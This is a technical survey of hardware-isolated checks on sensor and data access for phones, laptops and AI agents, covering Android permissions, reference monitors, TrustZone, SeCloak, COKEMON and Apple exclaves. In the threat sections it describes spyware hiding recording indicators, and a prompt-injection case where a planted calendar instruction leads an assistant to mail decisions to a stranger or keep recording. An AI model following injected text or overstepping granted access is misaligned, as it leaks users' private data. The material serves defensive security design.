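# Hardware-Isolated Control of AI Agents' Access to Sensors and Private Data

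## Reference monitors, untrusted operating systems and AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a learned model, usually a large language model, chooses actions, such as reading a file or turning on the microphone, and carries them out through tools. On a phone or laptop, the operating system normally checks whether a program is allowed to use the microphone, the camera, the user's location or a private file. Hardware-isolated control moves all or part of this check to a place that the main operating system cannot read or change, such as a separate processor, a protected mode of the main processor or a protected virtual machine. A checker that runs there is called an isolated mediator. The ideas behind this approach come from work on shared military computers in the early 1970s.

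### How a phone grants the microphone or a file

Android gives each installed app its own numeric user ID. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019) describes how Android uses this ID to check permissions. The developer lists the app's possible permissions in a manifest file. The app must also ask the user for sensitive permissions while it is running, and since Android 11 the user can grant microphone access once or only while the app is in use. Android stores the answer in a central file. When the app requests the location, for example, the location service looks up the app's user ID and queries a permission service to check whether that ID has the location permission.

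The kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, controls access to files directly. An app's private directory belongs to the app's user ID, and the kernel blocks other apps from opening it. A second set of rules, SELinux, limits what even system processes may access.

In an older revision of the audio service from the Android Open Source Project (2012), a short function controls access to the microphone. It tests whether the calling app holds the recording permission and then reads the caller's user ID. If the ID belongs to root, the administrator account, the function returns "yes" without checking a record of each app's allowed operations. According to a comment in the code, developers wanted this exception so they could run tests from the command line. A later change to the code, Laurent's *audio flinger*, moved the recording check to another system service, where it remained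 ordinary software inside the operating system.

Android's permission checks depend on the kernel. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) describes the device drivers, process isolation and the channel through which apps call services as parts of the kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel can therefore falsify the user ID that a service receives, rewrite the stored permissions, or patch the audio service in memory. The attacker can also bypass the service and capture sound directly from the microphone's driver. The *Audio Capture* entry (2017) in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists AbstractEmu, an Android malware family that can grant itself microphone permission. Apps have been able to reach vulnerabilities in the kernel, and *The Android Platform Security Model* (2023) attributes 59% of these to a single system call,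 which Android 6 restricted.

iPhones offer a well-documented case. Normally, as Kaspersky's *Predator vs. iPhone* explains, an app calls a system function, and if the user has given permission, iOS switches on the camera or microphone and updates a coloured dot in the status bar. Avraham and Ke (2026), in *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators*, took apart a sample of Predator, commercial spyware that goes to work after its operators have broken into the phone by other means. With kernel-level access, Predator places a hook in the process that draws the home screen. Whenever a sensor's status changes, the hook overwrites one pointer with zero, iOS silently drops the update, and neither the camera's dot nor the microphone's appears. Another module finds the camera code in the media process and redirects execution past the access check. Whatever the user chose in the settings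 no longer affects the outcome.

A designer who plans for this case treats the operating system as untrusted, which means assuming that an attacker controls it, including the kernel.

### Anderson's three requirements

The standard for judging this sort of check comes from a 1972 study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine but feared that a legitimate user would write programs to break out of their own share of it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported that a panel of specialists had proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write"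 in the cells. Anderson used "reference monitor" only for the concept and had a separate term for the hardware and software that implement it, but "reference monitor" now commonly covers both.

An implementation has to meet three requirements:

- Every access must pass through it. Security engineers call this complete mediation.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
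- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

Anderson illustrated all three failures with the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a device, the program had to call GCOS, and most of GCOS ran with the register's check suspended, so some accesses went unchecked. GCOS could not itself serve as the monitor because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. As evidence that GCOS was open to tampering, Anderson mentioned only that several teams had already broken in. Predator's redirected camera check is a present-day failure to prevent tampering.

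Anderson reasoned that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small. The whole apparatus is now called the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. On an ordinary phone, the TCB for the microphone includes the entire kernel, which is many times the size of GCOS. An isolated mediator is meant to remove the kernel from the TCB for decisions about microphone access.

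Anderson also noted that the reference monitor concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that the hardware works, and that communication between user and system is protected. The last assumption is hard to meet on a phone, where the operating system normally controls the touchscreen. A mediator that receives the user's consent through an untrusted operating system cannot distinguish a real tap from a forged one. It needs a trusted path, a connection to the user that other software can neither read nor imitate. The monitor also gets its list of permissions from outside, so it can enforce the list perfectly and still allow an access the user would not have wanted.

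### Where the check can run

Anderson's panel recommended looking at two ways of separating the security functions from everything else. One was to spread the operating system over physically separate machines, and the other was to run a small control program that gives each user a virtual machine. Current hardware has later versions of both, many of which are trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is a hardware-protected area whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or alter.

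A coprocessor is a processor separate from the main one, here with its own memory and software. The main operating system can send it messages but cannot access its memory. The coprocessor can guard only what it is wired to control, such as a sensor whose data or power line runs through it.

Arm's TrustZone divides a single processor into a normal world, which runs the main operating system, and a secure world. The hardware can assign memory and devices to either world, and it blocks the normal world from accessing anything assigned to the secure world. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of protected hardware for AI agents, describes TrustZone as widely used in phones and other edge devices.

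A hypervisor is a layer of software beneath the operating system that controls which memory the operating system can reach. It can block even the kernel from reaching part of a program's memory, and that protected part is called a hypervisor-protected enclave. The hypervisor is then part of the TCB, so an attacker who takes it over can access the enclave's memory.

In a confidential virtual machine (cVM), the hardware protects the virtual machine's memory and processor state from both the host operating system and the hypervisor. A cVM can hold a complete agent and its own operating system. Forough and colleagues note the drawback that a cVM has a larger trusted computing base (TCB) than an enclave holding selected parts of one application. Intel and AMD build support for cVMs into server processors, and Arm has specified a version for its newer designs.

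Android phones already keep cryptographic keys behind a hardware boundary, where even the kernel cannot read them. The recording check described above runs outside that boundary, so it has no such protection from the kernel.

Isolation alone does not show others that it is in force, so the hardware provides signed evidence, called attestation. Suppose a speech-recognition server accepts audio only from a genuine mediator. When the protected area starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there, adds platform details such as the firmware version, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The server sends a secret or accepts data only after it has checked the signature and confirmed that the fingerprint matches the one it expects.

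Attestation proves only which software the hardware loaded, and software with a bug still has a valid fingerprint. The evidence may be stale unless it includes a fresh challenge from the verifier. Forough and colleagues point out that an agent's memory store, its tools and the path from the main processor to a graphics processor may all lie outside the area that attestation covers. Even a fingerprint that covers all of a learned model's weights does not show what the model will do after reading a particular e-mail.

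### From a sentence to a tool call

A user might ask a phone assistant to record a ten-minute meeting and put the decisions in the calendar. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such agents run. The agent's runtime, the ordinary program around the model, combines its standing instructions, stored facts about the user, descriptions of the available tools and the request into one text. The model returns a structured reply that names a tool and its arguments, such as a recorder and a duration of 600 seconds. The runtime parses the reply, runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. Further rounds transcribe the audio, find the meeting in the calendar and write the entry. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

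The operating system receives a request for the microphone from a program that holds the microphone permission, but it never receives the user's sentence. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces how a user's request becomes a goal, then a plan, then tool calls, then a concrete operation, and warns that this operation may differ materially from what the user asked. In the meeting example, the ten minutes may be passed along as a number in a tool call, but the reason for recording is not passed along in any form that a permission check can use.

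Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four combined trusted and untrusted material in one shared text. The user's request sits beside web pages, e-mails and tool results, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious e-mail could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Pirch and colleagues also found that all four agents enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so the rules were no better protected than the code most exposed to attack.

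A confused deputy is a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. This older concept describes what goes wrong with the agent's authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, although the user had no permission to write to that file. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write.

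Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would use its own capability to write its statistics and one from the user to write the debugging output. This works because a programmer can specify in the code which capability to use for each task. In an AI agent, however, the model chooses each time, based on text that strangers may have partly written.

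### Two threats to the same meeting

The assistant needs the microphone for ten minutes, somewhere to keep the audio, a speech-to-text model, and read and write access to the calendar. It also needs the network if the speech model or the calendar is on a server. An attacker who controls the operating system, which runs beneath the assistant, threatens all of this. An agent can also threaten it by misusing access it was properly given, even if no part of the phone is compromised.

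| What the task needs | An attacker who controls the operating system could | An agent that misuses its access could |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone for ten minutes | Record at any time and hide the indicator | Keep recording after the meeting, or start again later under the same permission |
| Storage for audio and transcript | Copy or alter either one | Keep the audio indefinitely, or open unrelated files that it may also read |
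| Speech-to-text model | Intercept the audio, or substitute another transcript | Send the audio to a service that the user did not choose |
| Calendar | Read every appointment and forge entries | Copy private appointments into a shared entry, or add an outsider as a guest |

The case in the last cell can easily arise. Suppose the meeting invitation came from outside the company, and its description includes an instruction for assistants to add a certain address to any follow-up entry. The agent reads the description to find out which meeting the user means and follows the instruction, and the calendar service mails the decisions to a stranger. The user had allowed the agent to read and write calendar entries. As with Hardy's compiler, the agent used the user's authority to carry out someone else's instruction. Misuse can also happen without an attacker, for example if a model misjudges when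 the meeting has ended and records a private conversation.

A defence against a compromised operating system may not stop an AI agent from misusing data, and a defence against agent misuse may not withstand a compromised operating system. A mediator in TrustZone can keep a compromised kernel away from the microphone and still give ten minutes of audio to an agent that will send it to the wrong place. Filters that check for injected instructions run as software, and Forough and colleagues observe that an adversary with enough privilege in a lower layer of the system can bypass them.

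Each threat can also enable the other. An attacker in the kernel who cannot read a protected agent's memory may still control the agent's inputs, and can insert an instruction into a calendar entry or a tool's output before the agent receives it. Conversely, an injected instruction can make an agent with command-line access run code that attacks the kernel.

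## SeCloak: switching phone sensors off beneath the operating system

Once spyware such as Predator has reached the kernel, the phone's own microphone setting no longer offers any protection. *SeCloak* (Lentz, Sen and colleagues, 2018) lets users switch off cameras, microphones and radios through a small kernel in TrustZone's secure world, which keeps them off whatever Android does. It is intended for journalists who must not be tracked while they meet a source, and for people who want to be sure that nothing is recording a private meeting. Its security depends on the hardware, the start-up code and the secure kernel, but not on the operating system or apps.

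### How TrustZone assigns a device to a world

Software operates a device by reading and writing memory addresses that connect to the device's controls rather than to ordinary memory. To start a microphone, for example, a driver writes values to the audio controller's addresses. TrustZone adds a bit to every access to show whether the processor was in the normal or the secure world. Circuits between the processor and the devices check this bit and block normal-world access to any device that secure-world software has marked as secure-only.

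The circuits that protect peripherals differ between chip makers (Lentz, 2020, *Assurance and Control over Sensitive Data on Personal Devices*). On the i.MX6, the chip in the SeCloak prototype, the Central Security Unit holds the protection settings for peripherals. A separate controller holds those for memory and keeps Linux out of the secure kernel's share. Some devices can read and write memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The secure kernel makes these accesses count as normal-world too, because Linux could otherwise direct a device to overwrite the secure kernel.

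The secure kernel identifies the phone's hardware from a device tree, a file that lists every device and how it connects to the others. At start-up, code in read-only memory checks the signature on the bootloader, which then checks the secure kernel and the device tree. Lentz and colleagues extended the usual format with a name that users understand, such as "microphone", and the protection setting that locks the device. They warn that the file has to be complete, because the secure kernel cannot block a device that is not listed.

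### One "microphone off" command

The user opens an ordinary Android app, sets the microphone to "off" and taps a button. The app encodes the settings as a string of bits, and a Linux driver passes them to the secure kernel using a processor instruction called the secure monitor call. The app and driver are untrusted, so malware may have changed "off" to "on" before the settings reach the secure kernel.

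Before applying new settings, SeCloak's secure kernel takes sole control of the display and hardware buttons. It displays the settings it received and lights an LED that Linux cannot access. If the user turned the microphone off but the screen shows it as on, the user can tell that something has altered the request and presses Back. If the settings are right, the user presses Home. The secure kernel reads the button directly, so malware cannot fake the press. The kernel then searches the device tree for everything labelled "microphone" and sets the matching protections. If a device has no protection of its own, the search moves up to the bus it is on.

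This is a trusted path as defined in the previous section, but it relies on the user to check the LED, which is the only way to tell the real confirmation screen from an imitation by malware. Unlike Apple's camera indicator, the LED shows only that the secure kernel controls the screen, not whether a sensor is running.

Suppose that spyware in the Linux kernel tries to start the microphone. Its access to the audio controller carries the normal-world bit, so the protection circuit returns a bus error. The secure kernel has set the processor to enter the secure world on such an error, which Linux would normally handle itself. A handler there identifies the failed instruction and the address it tried to reach, then applies the policy for that address. If the disabled device is on the main system bus, writes have no effect and reads return zero. If it is on a peripheral bus, the driver gets an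 error. Linux then continues with the next instruction. A benign driver usually retries a few times and gives up. When the camera is off, the camera app shows an error message after a few seconds.

The i.MX6 locks devices in groups. One setting covers 64 general-purpose pins, for example, and the touchscreen needs only one of them. To lock a single device, the secure kernel may have to lock its whole group and then carry out the permitted accesses on Linux's behalf, which is harder than refusing every access.

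Restarting the phone turns every device back on, because Linux has to detect the hardware at start-up to work properly. Malware could exploit this by restarting an idle phone unnoticed. The secure kernel therefore blocks Linux's restart requests while any device is off. The user can still force a restart with a sequence of physical key presses.

### The prototype and its cost

Lentz and colleagues ran SeCloak under Android 7.1.1 on a Nitrogen6Q, a development board with a four-core i.MX6 chip. The secure kernel has just under 15,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 13 million for Linux. Android needed no changes, but Linux needed one changed line and an extra module for calling the secure kernel. The changed line stops the processor from buffering accesses to devices, so that each error can be traced to the instruction that caused it. An attacker who reverses the change still cannot reach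 a locked device, but is likely to break the other devices in its group.

Intercepting a register access makes it slower. Reading one of the Wi-Fi controller's registers took 0.11 microseconds on unmodified Linux and 1.14 microseconds when the secure kernel intercepted the read. Writing took 0.29 and 1.19 microseconds. Yet interception had no visible effect on the time to send or receive a 10-megabyte file over Wi-Fi, because the controller moves the data by DMA and each packet needs only a few tens of register accesses. The team expected cameras and displays to behave similarly but timed only Wi-Fi.

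### What an on/off switch cannot express

SeCloak blocks the microphone for the entire normal world, where a meeting assistant and spyware alike would run. The secure kernel receives only a read or write at some address, which doesn't show which app wanted the audio or why.

To let the assistant record the ten-minute meeting, the user would switch the microphone on beforehand and off afterwards, confirming each change with the Home button. Neither spyware nor a misbehaving agent can record outside those ten minutes, which is an improvement over the phone's own setting. However, a compromised kernel can also record during the meeting. SeCloak has no timer, so the microphone stays on if the user forgets to switch it off.

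SeCloak also cannot control where the recording goes. If the speech-to-text model runs on the phone, the user could switch off the radios during the meeting. But once the radios come back on, a compromised kernel could send a copy of the audio it had kept, and an agent following a planted instruction could email out the decisions.

Other designs support more detailed policies. Lentz and colleagues describe an earlier one, trust leases, in which an app asks the user to put the phone in a restricted mode until some condition is met, such as four hours having passed. Trust leases can therefore limit how long a restriction lasts, but they run inside Android and Linux and depend on both being secure. SeCloak's successor, AIO, keeps enforcement in the secure world and applies policies along the path from a sensor to an app. In an example from Lentz, the user lets several apps read the phone's location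 but reduces the precision for some. AIO can thus treat apps differently, but a policy on precision does not show what an app uses the location for.

### How well the secure world resists tampering

The locks work only if attackers cannot take over the secure world, and attackers have taken it over on commercial phones. In *SoK*, a survey of TrustZone systems, Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020) analysed 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018, mostly about products from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro. Of these, 124 came from CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. Of those 124 entries, 53 were critical, compared with 242 of the 1,647 entries for Linux in the same period. The comparison is rough, because some vendors report bugs more diligently than others and Qualcomm accounted for 74% of the TrustZone entries.

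About two thirds of the programming errors were failures to check inputs or outputs properly, such as buffer overflows. Cerdeira and colleagues also found design weaknesses. Many of the systems lacked defences that ordinary operating systems have, such as loading code at unpredictable addresses. Some also gave too much power to trusted applications, the programs that run in the secure world. On Qualcomm's system, any trusted application could reach the normal world's memory, so an attacker who took over the one that handles copy protection for video could then take over Android. The hardware also leaked information, for instance through the caches.

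Newer work suggests the problem persists. In *TÄMU*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an emulator to test 67 trusted applications from four secure-world systems with automatically generated inputs. They found 17 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 of the applications.

Meeting Anderson's tamper-proof requirement therefore takes more than TrustZone's hardware. The hardware stops Linux from writing to the secure kernel's memory, but Linux can still send requests, and a bug in the code that handles them may let an attacker take control. SeCloak keeps this exposure small by adding only two calls, one that takes a row of bits as its argument and one that takes no arguments. However, the handler for refused accesses must also decode instructions that a hostile kernel can choose, so a bug there could be just as damaging.

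SeCloak's secure kernel is a cut-down version of OP-TEE, Linaro's open-source system for the secure world. Cerdeira and colleagues identified 15 reports of memory-protection bugs in OP-TEE, including one that could let the normal operating system run code in the secure world. They excluded research prototypes, so it is unclear whether SeCloak inherited any of these bugs. SeCloak's kernel is small enough that a thorough check is conceivable. For comparison, seL4, a small kernel with a formal proof of correctness, has about 19,000 lines. Lentz and colleagues did not attempt such a proof for SeCloak.

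On a phone, SeCloak would probably also have to share the secure world with other software. The prototype had the secure world to itself, but the Samsung Galaxy S7 in the survey came with 33 loadable trusted applications. Cerdeira, Martins and colleagues (2022) point out in *ReZone* that the trusted operating system beneath such applications has unrestricted access to the memory of both worlds. An attacker who used a faulty fingerprint or payment application to get into that operating system could unlock the microphone without finding any bug in SeCloak's own code.

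### COKEMON: separate monitors with their own devices

One remedy is to split up the security software. *COKEMON* (Thorens and Shinde, USENIX Security 2026) runs several monitors on one machine and isolates each from the others and from Linux. It uses a newer Arm feature, the Confidential Computing Architecture, in which a table records what may access each 4-kilobyte block of memory. COKEMON has one table for Linux and one for each monitor. To hand over control, Linux or a monitor calls the firmware, which saves the processor's state and loads the recipient's table. The firmware makes no decisions about access, because the tables are fixed when the machine starts.

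Since software controls devices through memory addresses, the same tables can assign a device to a single monitor. The device's addresses are open in that monitor's table and closed in all the others. DMA complicates this because the unit that checks devices' memory accesses has one table for the whole machine and cannot identify the owner of the device making a request. Thorens and Shinde offer two solutions. Either the monitors own no devices and their memory is closed to all DMA, or an additional monitor takes over the DMA settings from Linux and checks every change.

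If an attacker takes over one monitor, the others remain protected, and the damage depends on what that monitor could reach. Taking over a monitor that only stores logs would compromise those logs, but taking over one that controls Linux's page tables, which determine what memory each program can use, would give the attacker the whole kernel. The firmware remains part of every monitor's trusted computing base (TCB).

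The prototype needed about 300 changed lines in the firmware and 500 in Linux. Thorens and Shinde built three monitors to protect Linux's code and page tables, its logs, and its DMA settings, and measured slowdowns of 0 to 13% on realistic workloads. The board they used for these measurements does not support the access tables, so they used Arm's simulator to test whether the design worked. For simplicity, they also gave the monitors access to all of Linux's memory, although the design calls for giving each one only what it needs.

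None of the three monitors guards a microphone. A monitor that did would keep permanent control of the microphone and pass audio to Linux through shared memory, so it could apply a rule to each request, such as a ten-minute limit. But it would need its own microphone driver, which would add to the code that has to be correct. SeCloak doesn't need a microphone driver because it only blocks the microphone and never operates it.

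## Apple's camera and microphone indicators on a compromised Mac

The MacBook Neo, a laptop that Apple released in 2026, protects the warning that a sensor is in use, whereas SeCloak blocks the sensor outright. A green dot appears in a corner of the laptop's screen while the camera is on. Apple claims that software cannot use the camera without the dot appearing, even with root or kernel privileges. Predator needed only kernel-level access to hide the equivalent dots on an iPhone.

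### Apple's claim and what lies behind it

Apple made the claim in its Platform Security guide, a public reference on how its products protect data. TidBITS's *What's New in Apple's Platform Security Guide* lists it as the only change in the March 2026 version. The new entry, *Mac on-screen camera indicator light*, has two sentences, both about the camera only. In one, Apple credits a combination of system software and "dedicated silicon elements" in the A18 Pro, the Neo's main chip. In the other, Apple describes what it designed the architecture to prevent, which is slightly weaker than promising that nobody can bypass it.

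Daring Fireball's *Apple's Platform Security Guide Adds a Brief Note* (2026) remarked on the lack of technical detail. Guilherme Rambo, a developer who studies the low-level workings of Apple's systems, soon sent the site an explanation, which it quoted in *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera*. According to Rambo, the camera indicator's code runs in an exclave, a piece of software isolated from the main kernel, and draws the light directly on the display hardware. He added that the microphone indicator works the same way, a point Apple's entry does not cover.

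Most public knowledge of exclaves comes from people who have reverse-engineered Apple's software. *Modern iOS Security Features* (Steffin and Classen, 2025) gives the most detailed account, based on iOS 18.4 and the parts of the kernel's source code that Apple publishes. It predates the Neo. When Steffin and Classen tried exclave functions on an M4 Mac mini with macOS 15.4.1, the kernel reported them as unsupported. ANE Guide's *Security and isolation*, an unofficial manual on Apple's neural engine, describes exclave code running on the newer M5 chip, so Apple has since brought exclaves to more of its hardware. The claim that the Neo's indicator works like the iPhone's is still an inference, based mainly on Rambo's account.

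### How an exclave keeps the kernel out

On recent Apple chips, the kernel cannot write page tables directly. It must request changes through the Secure Page Table Monitor, a small program with higher privileges. The monitor gives every block of physical memory a type and checks each request against a list of types that the kernel may use. Steffin and Classen extracted this list from the monitor's code. It includes the kernel's own memory and two types of memory that exclaves share with the kernel. It excludes the exclaves' private memory and a further type that appears to cover the registers of devices that belong to exclaves.

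Apple's *Operating system integrity* states that the monitor should protect page tables even from an attacker who can write to kernel memory. On iPhones, the monitor also helps ensure that only signed code runs. Macs are meant to run any code, so Apple omits that rule on them but keeps the page-table protection. Malware may therefore run on a Neo and take over its kernel but still be unable to access an exclave's memory.

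The protection has to extend to the camera's control registers. If a compromised kernel could write to them, it could start the camera without involving the exclave. Apple has not explained how the Neo prevents this, though giving those registers the exclave-only type would do so.

Exclaves have their own operating-system kernel, which Apple calls the secure kernel. It runs in a protected processor mode beneath the page-table monitor and handles requests from the exclaves, such as a request to share a block of memory with macOS. The main kernel can call on a set of exclave resources, including sensors, audio buffers and services, which the system lists at start-up and does not change afterwards.

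To record sound on a recent iPhone, a program with the right permissions makes a series of requests through the main kernel. It gets references to the microphone and an audio buffer, starts the microphone, and copies the sound out of the buffer. In Apple's source code, a comment on the start request reads: "Start accessing a sensor and cause any indicators to display." The same request starts the microphone and displays the indicator, so there is no separate indicator request for malware to omit.

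The older design was much weaker. On an iPhone 8, which has no exclaves, Steffin and Classen hid the camera dot by injecting a short script into an ordinary background process. Before the system drew the dot, the script emptied the list of apps using the camera.

It is less certain how the newer light reaches the screen. Steffin and Classen found an exclave service whose name suggests a link to the coprocessor that drives the screen. They guess that an exclave tells this coprocessor to show the dot, which would agree with Rambo's account. But when they traced the process on an iPhone that Apple supplies to security researchers, an ordinary program seemed to do part of the drawing, contrary to their expectations.

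They also tried to use the microphone from code they had injected into the phone's speech service. The kernel reported success at every step, but the buffer contained only zeros and no light appeared. Because they captured no sound, the experiment does not show that anyone can record without the light.

A reader of *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights* (Schneier on Security, 2026) asked what stops malware from drawing over the on-screen indicator dot. Apple's claim holds only if the display hardware puts the dot on top of whatever macOS draws there. Apple had not publicly documented the technique, according to heise online's *MacBook Neo*.

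### Exclaves are not the Secure Enclave

The similar names have caused confusion. When the M4 and A18 came out, some people claimed the chips contained a new "Secure Exclave Processor". The Eclectic Light Company's *Do M4 chips have a new security processor?* concludes that exclaves on Macs have no processor of their own. They run on the main processor's cores and on the neural engine.

The Secure Enclave is a separate coprocessor that runs its own operating system, sepOS. It stores and handles encryption keys and supports fingerprint and face recognition. An exclave takes turns with macOS on the main processor's cores, so its isolation depends on that processor's privilege levels and on the page-table monitor. A flaw in either could expose the exclave to the main kernel.

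### What has to work for each safeguard

Recent MacBook Pros and MacBook Airs have a dedicated light beside the camera. Daring Fireball explains that designers can wire such a light to the camera so that it must come on whenever the camera is on, whatever software is running. The user then has to trust the wiring and the lamp, but no software. A light that software switches on and off would not give this assurance.

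The Neo's trusted computing base is much larger. It includes the processor's privilege levels, the start-up code, the page-table monitor, the secure kernel, the exclave code that controls the sensor and its light, and the display hardware with its firmware. Apple loads its coprocessors' firmware into memory that the coprocessors cannot write to, and locks this restriction until the next restart. This prevents an attacker from changing the firmware but does not remove bugs in it.

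Daring Fireball concluded that it had been wrong to presume dedicated lights significantly more secure. Rambo more cautiously called the Neo's on-screen light "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light". His wording fits the evidence better, since every additional piece of software could contain a mistake. But if Rambo is right about the microphone, the on-screen design covers it too, which the light beside a camera does not.

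Apple laptops also have a safeguard that cuts off the microphone altogether when the lid is closed. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes a sensor that detects the closed lid, for instance from the hinge's angle, and sends a signal to a simple circuit that nobody can reprogram. After a delay of up to half a second, the circuit cuts either the microphone's data lines or an input the microphone needs to work, such as its clock signal. If the lid sensor needs calibration, Apple does this in the factory and then permanently locks the sensitive settings.

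Apple says all its laptops with Apple silicon have this disconnect, which would include the Neo. iPads from 2020 onwards have it too, and it takes effect when the user closes a compatible case. Neither the macOS kernel nor any firmware can turn the microphone back on while the lid is closed, but the user has to trust the lid sensor, the circuit and the factory calibration. Apple does not disconnect the camera, because the closed lid already covers it.

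The microphone disconnect depends only on whether the lid is open or closed. It doesn't stop spyware from listening while the lid is open, and when the lid is closed it blocks the legitimate assistant as well.

### What outsiders can check

Apple publishes the source code for the main kernel's side of the interface to exclaves, with some parts removed, but not for the secure kernel or the exclaves. Steffin and Classen therefore had to work from compiled programs with almost none of the original function names. They established which component calls which and how the page-table monitor separates the components' memory, but they could not follow the full path from a start request to the light on the screen because Apple had removed that part of the published code.

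Researchers also cannot observe the secure kernel while it runs on Apple's devices. The security firm Antid0te therefore built a platform that runs the kernel inside a hypervisor, where researchers can attach a debugger. In Antid0te's *Is the Secure Kernel really secure?*, Stefan Esser describes using the platform to test how the secure kernel handles a hostile exclave. To imitate an attacker who had already broken into the component that schedules exclaves, he altered that component to send the secure kernel a malformed request.

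The secure kernel takes a memory address from such a request, reads a number stored there, and uses it to choose a function from a table. It does not check whether the table has that many entries. Esser's number pointed past the end of the table, to text from the kernel's error messages. The kernel treated that text as the address of a function and crashed. Steffin and Classen had come across the same lookup in 2025 and had also found no such check.

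Esser also found that the secure kernel always loads at the same address and does not cryptographically sign the function pointers in this table. Apple's other software commonly randomises load addresses and signs pointers, and the exclaves use both defences heavily. He still believes that attackers can use this particular flaw only to cause a crash, because the memory after the table contains only text and zeros, neither of which can form an address that the attacker controls.

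To use a flaw of this kind against the indicator, an attacker in the macOS kernel would first have to break into an exclave through the narrow interface. Esser assumed that step without demonstrating it. His result is a reason to doubt how thoroughly Apple has hardened the secure kernel, but it is not a working attack on the Neo's indicator light.

Outside auditing is still at an early stage. A 2026 talk at Recon, a reverse-engineering conference, aimed to teach researchers how to find the exclaves' entry points and recover their message formats, which they need before they can look for bugs systematically. Steffin and Classen noticed similarities between Apple's secure kernel and seL4, but seL4's formal proof covers only seL4's own code. Anderson's third requirement was that someone can check the whole mechanism. Apple may have checked it for the Neo, but outsiders cannot yet do so.

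### The light during the meeting

Even a perfectly reliable indicator only notifies the user of an access and does not let them authorise it. An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse access before the sensor starts. The light comes on as the sensor starts, and the user then has to notice it, realise that nothing should be recording, and stop the program responsible.

The microphone indicator turns on when the assistant starts recording the ten-minute meeting and turns off when the recording ends. The assistant then writes the decisions in the calendar. If it has followed the planted instruction, it also sends them to an outsider. The indicator behaves the same way in both cases, and it is already off by the time the decisions leave the computer.

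An agent that keeps recording after the meeting would leave the light on. A user at the screen might notice it, but nobody will if the agent is working on an unattended Mac.

The dot also doesn't show which program is listening or why. According to the comment in Apple's source code, when several programs ask to start the same sensor, only the first request actually starts it. If a second agent began listening during the meeting, the microphone and the dot would therefore already be on, and the user would see no change. A compromised kernel doesn't need to start the microphone, because it can copy the assistant's audio as soon as the audio leaves the exclave's buffer for ordinary memory.

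Software outside the exclave largely decides which programs may use the sensor. Steffin and Classen found that the main kernel checks whether a program has the necessary rights before passing on its request. An attacker who controls that kernel can skip the check and may then be able to start the microphone for any program, though the indicator light would still be on. The check works on an uncompromised Mac, but it would not stop the hijacked assistant, because the assistant has the user's permission to record.

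## Separate processors for security-critical programs

SeCloak's secure kernel and Apple's exclaves take turns on the main processor with the operating system they guard against. *Minimizing a Smartphone's TCB for Security-Critical Programs* (Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a smartphone that avoids this sharing. A banking app, or a program that controls an insulin pump, would run on its own small processor. The program would have sole control of the screen, keyboard or network connection while it needed them.

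### Three properties and the attacks they remove

The design divides the phone into domains, each with its own processor and memory. The fast main processor belongs to the untrusted domain, which runs Android or Linux and all ordinary apps. Some domains each run a single security-critical program. Every device, such as the screen or the network adapter, has a domain whose microcontroller runs the device's driver. Another domain runs the resource manager, which controls which domain can use each device and when. OctopOS is the software that runs across all these domains.

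Physically isolated domains share no hardware. This prevents leaks through shared parts of a processor, especially the cache, which is a small, fast memory for recently used data. An attacker who shares a cache with a protected program can fill the cache with data, let the program run, and then time how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the program used. If the program looks up table entries that depend on a secret key, the attacker can gradually work out the key from these timings.

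*Obelix* (2025), which describes a defence against such leaks, lists two other sources: the buffer that stores address translations and the processor's execution units. It also notes that many TEEs' threat models exclude such attacks. Yao and colleagues cite several that succeeded against TrustZone and Intel's SGX enclaves. Separate memory also prevents Rowhammer attacks, in which a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

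In static partitioning, the manufacturer uses wiring to fix the boundaries between domains. In TrustZone, secure-world software programs the circuits that keep Linux out, so an attacker who takes over that software can let Linux in. Yao and colleagues' design has no such settings to change, because the processor that runs Android has no connection to the other domains' memory.

The third property, exclusive use, protects a device that several programs share, which wiring alone cannot do. Only one program at a time can reach the device, and the device's domain restarts from a clean state before and after each program's turn. Otherwise, a malicious app could use a malformed request to exploit a bug in the network driver and make it copy whatever the banking app sends next. Exclusive use keeps the attacker from reaching the driver during the banking app's turn, and the restarts erase any code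 planted beforehand and any data left afterwards.

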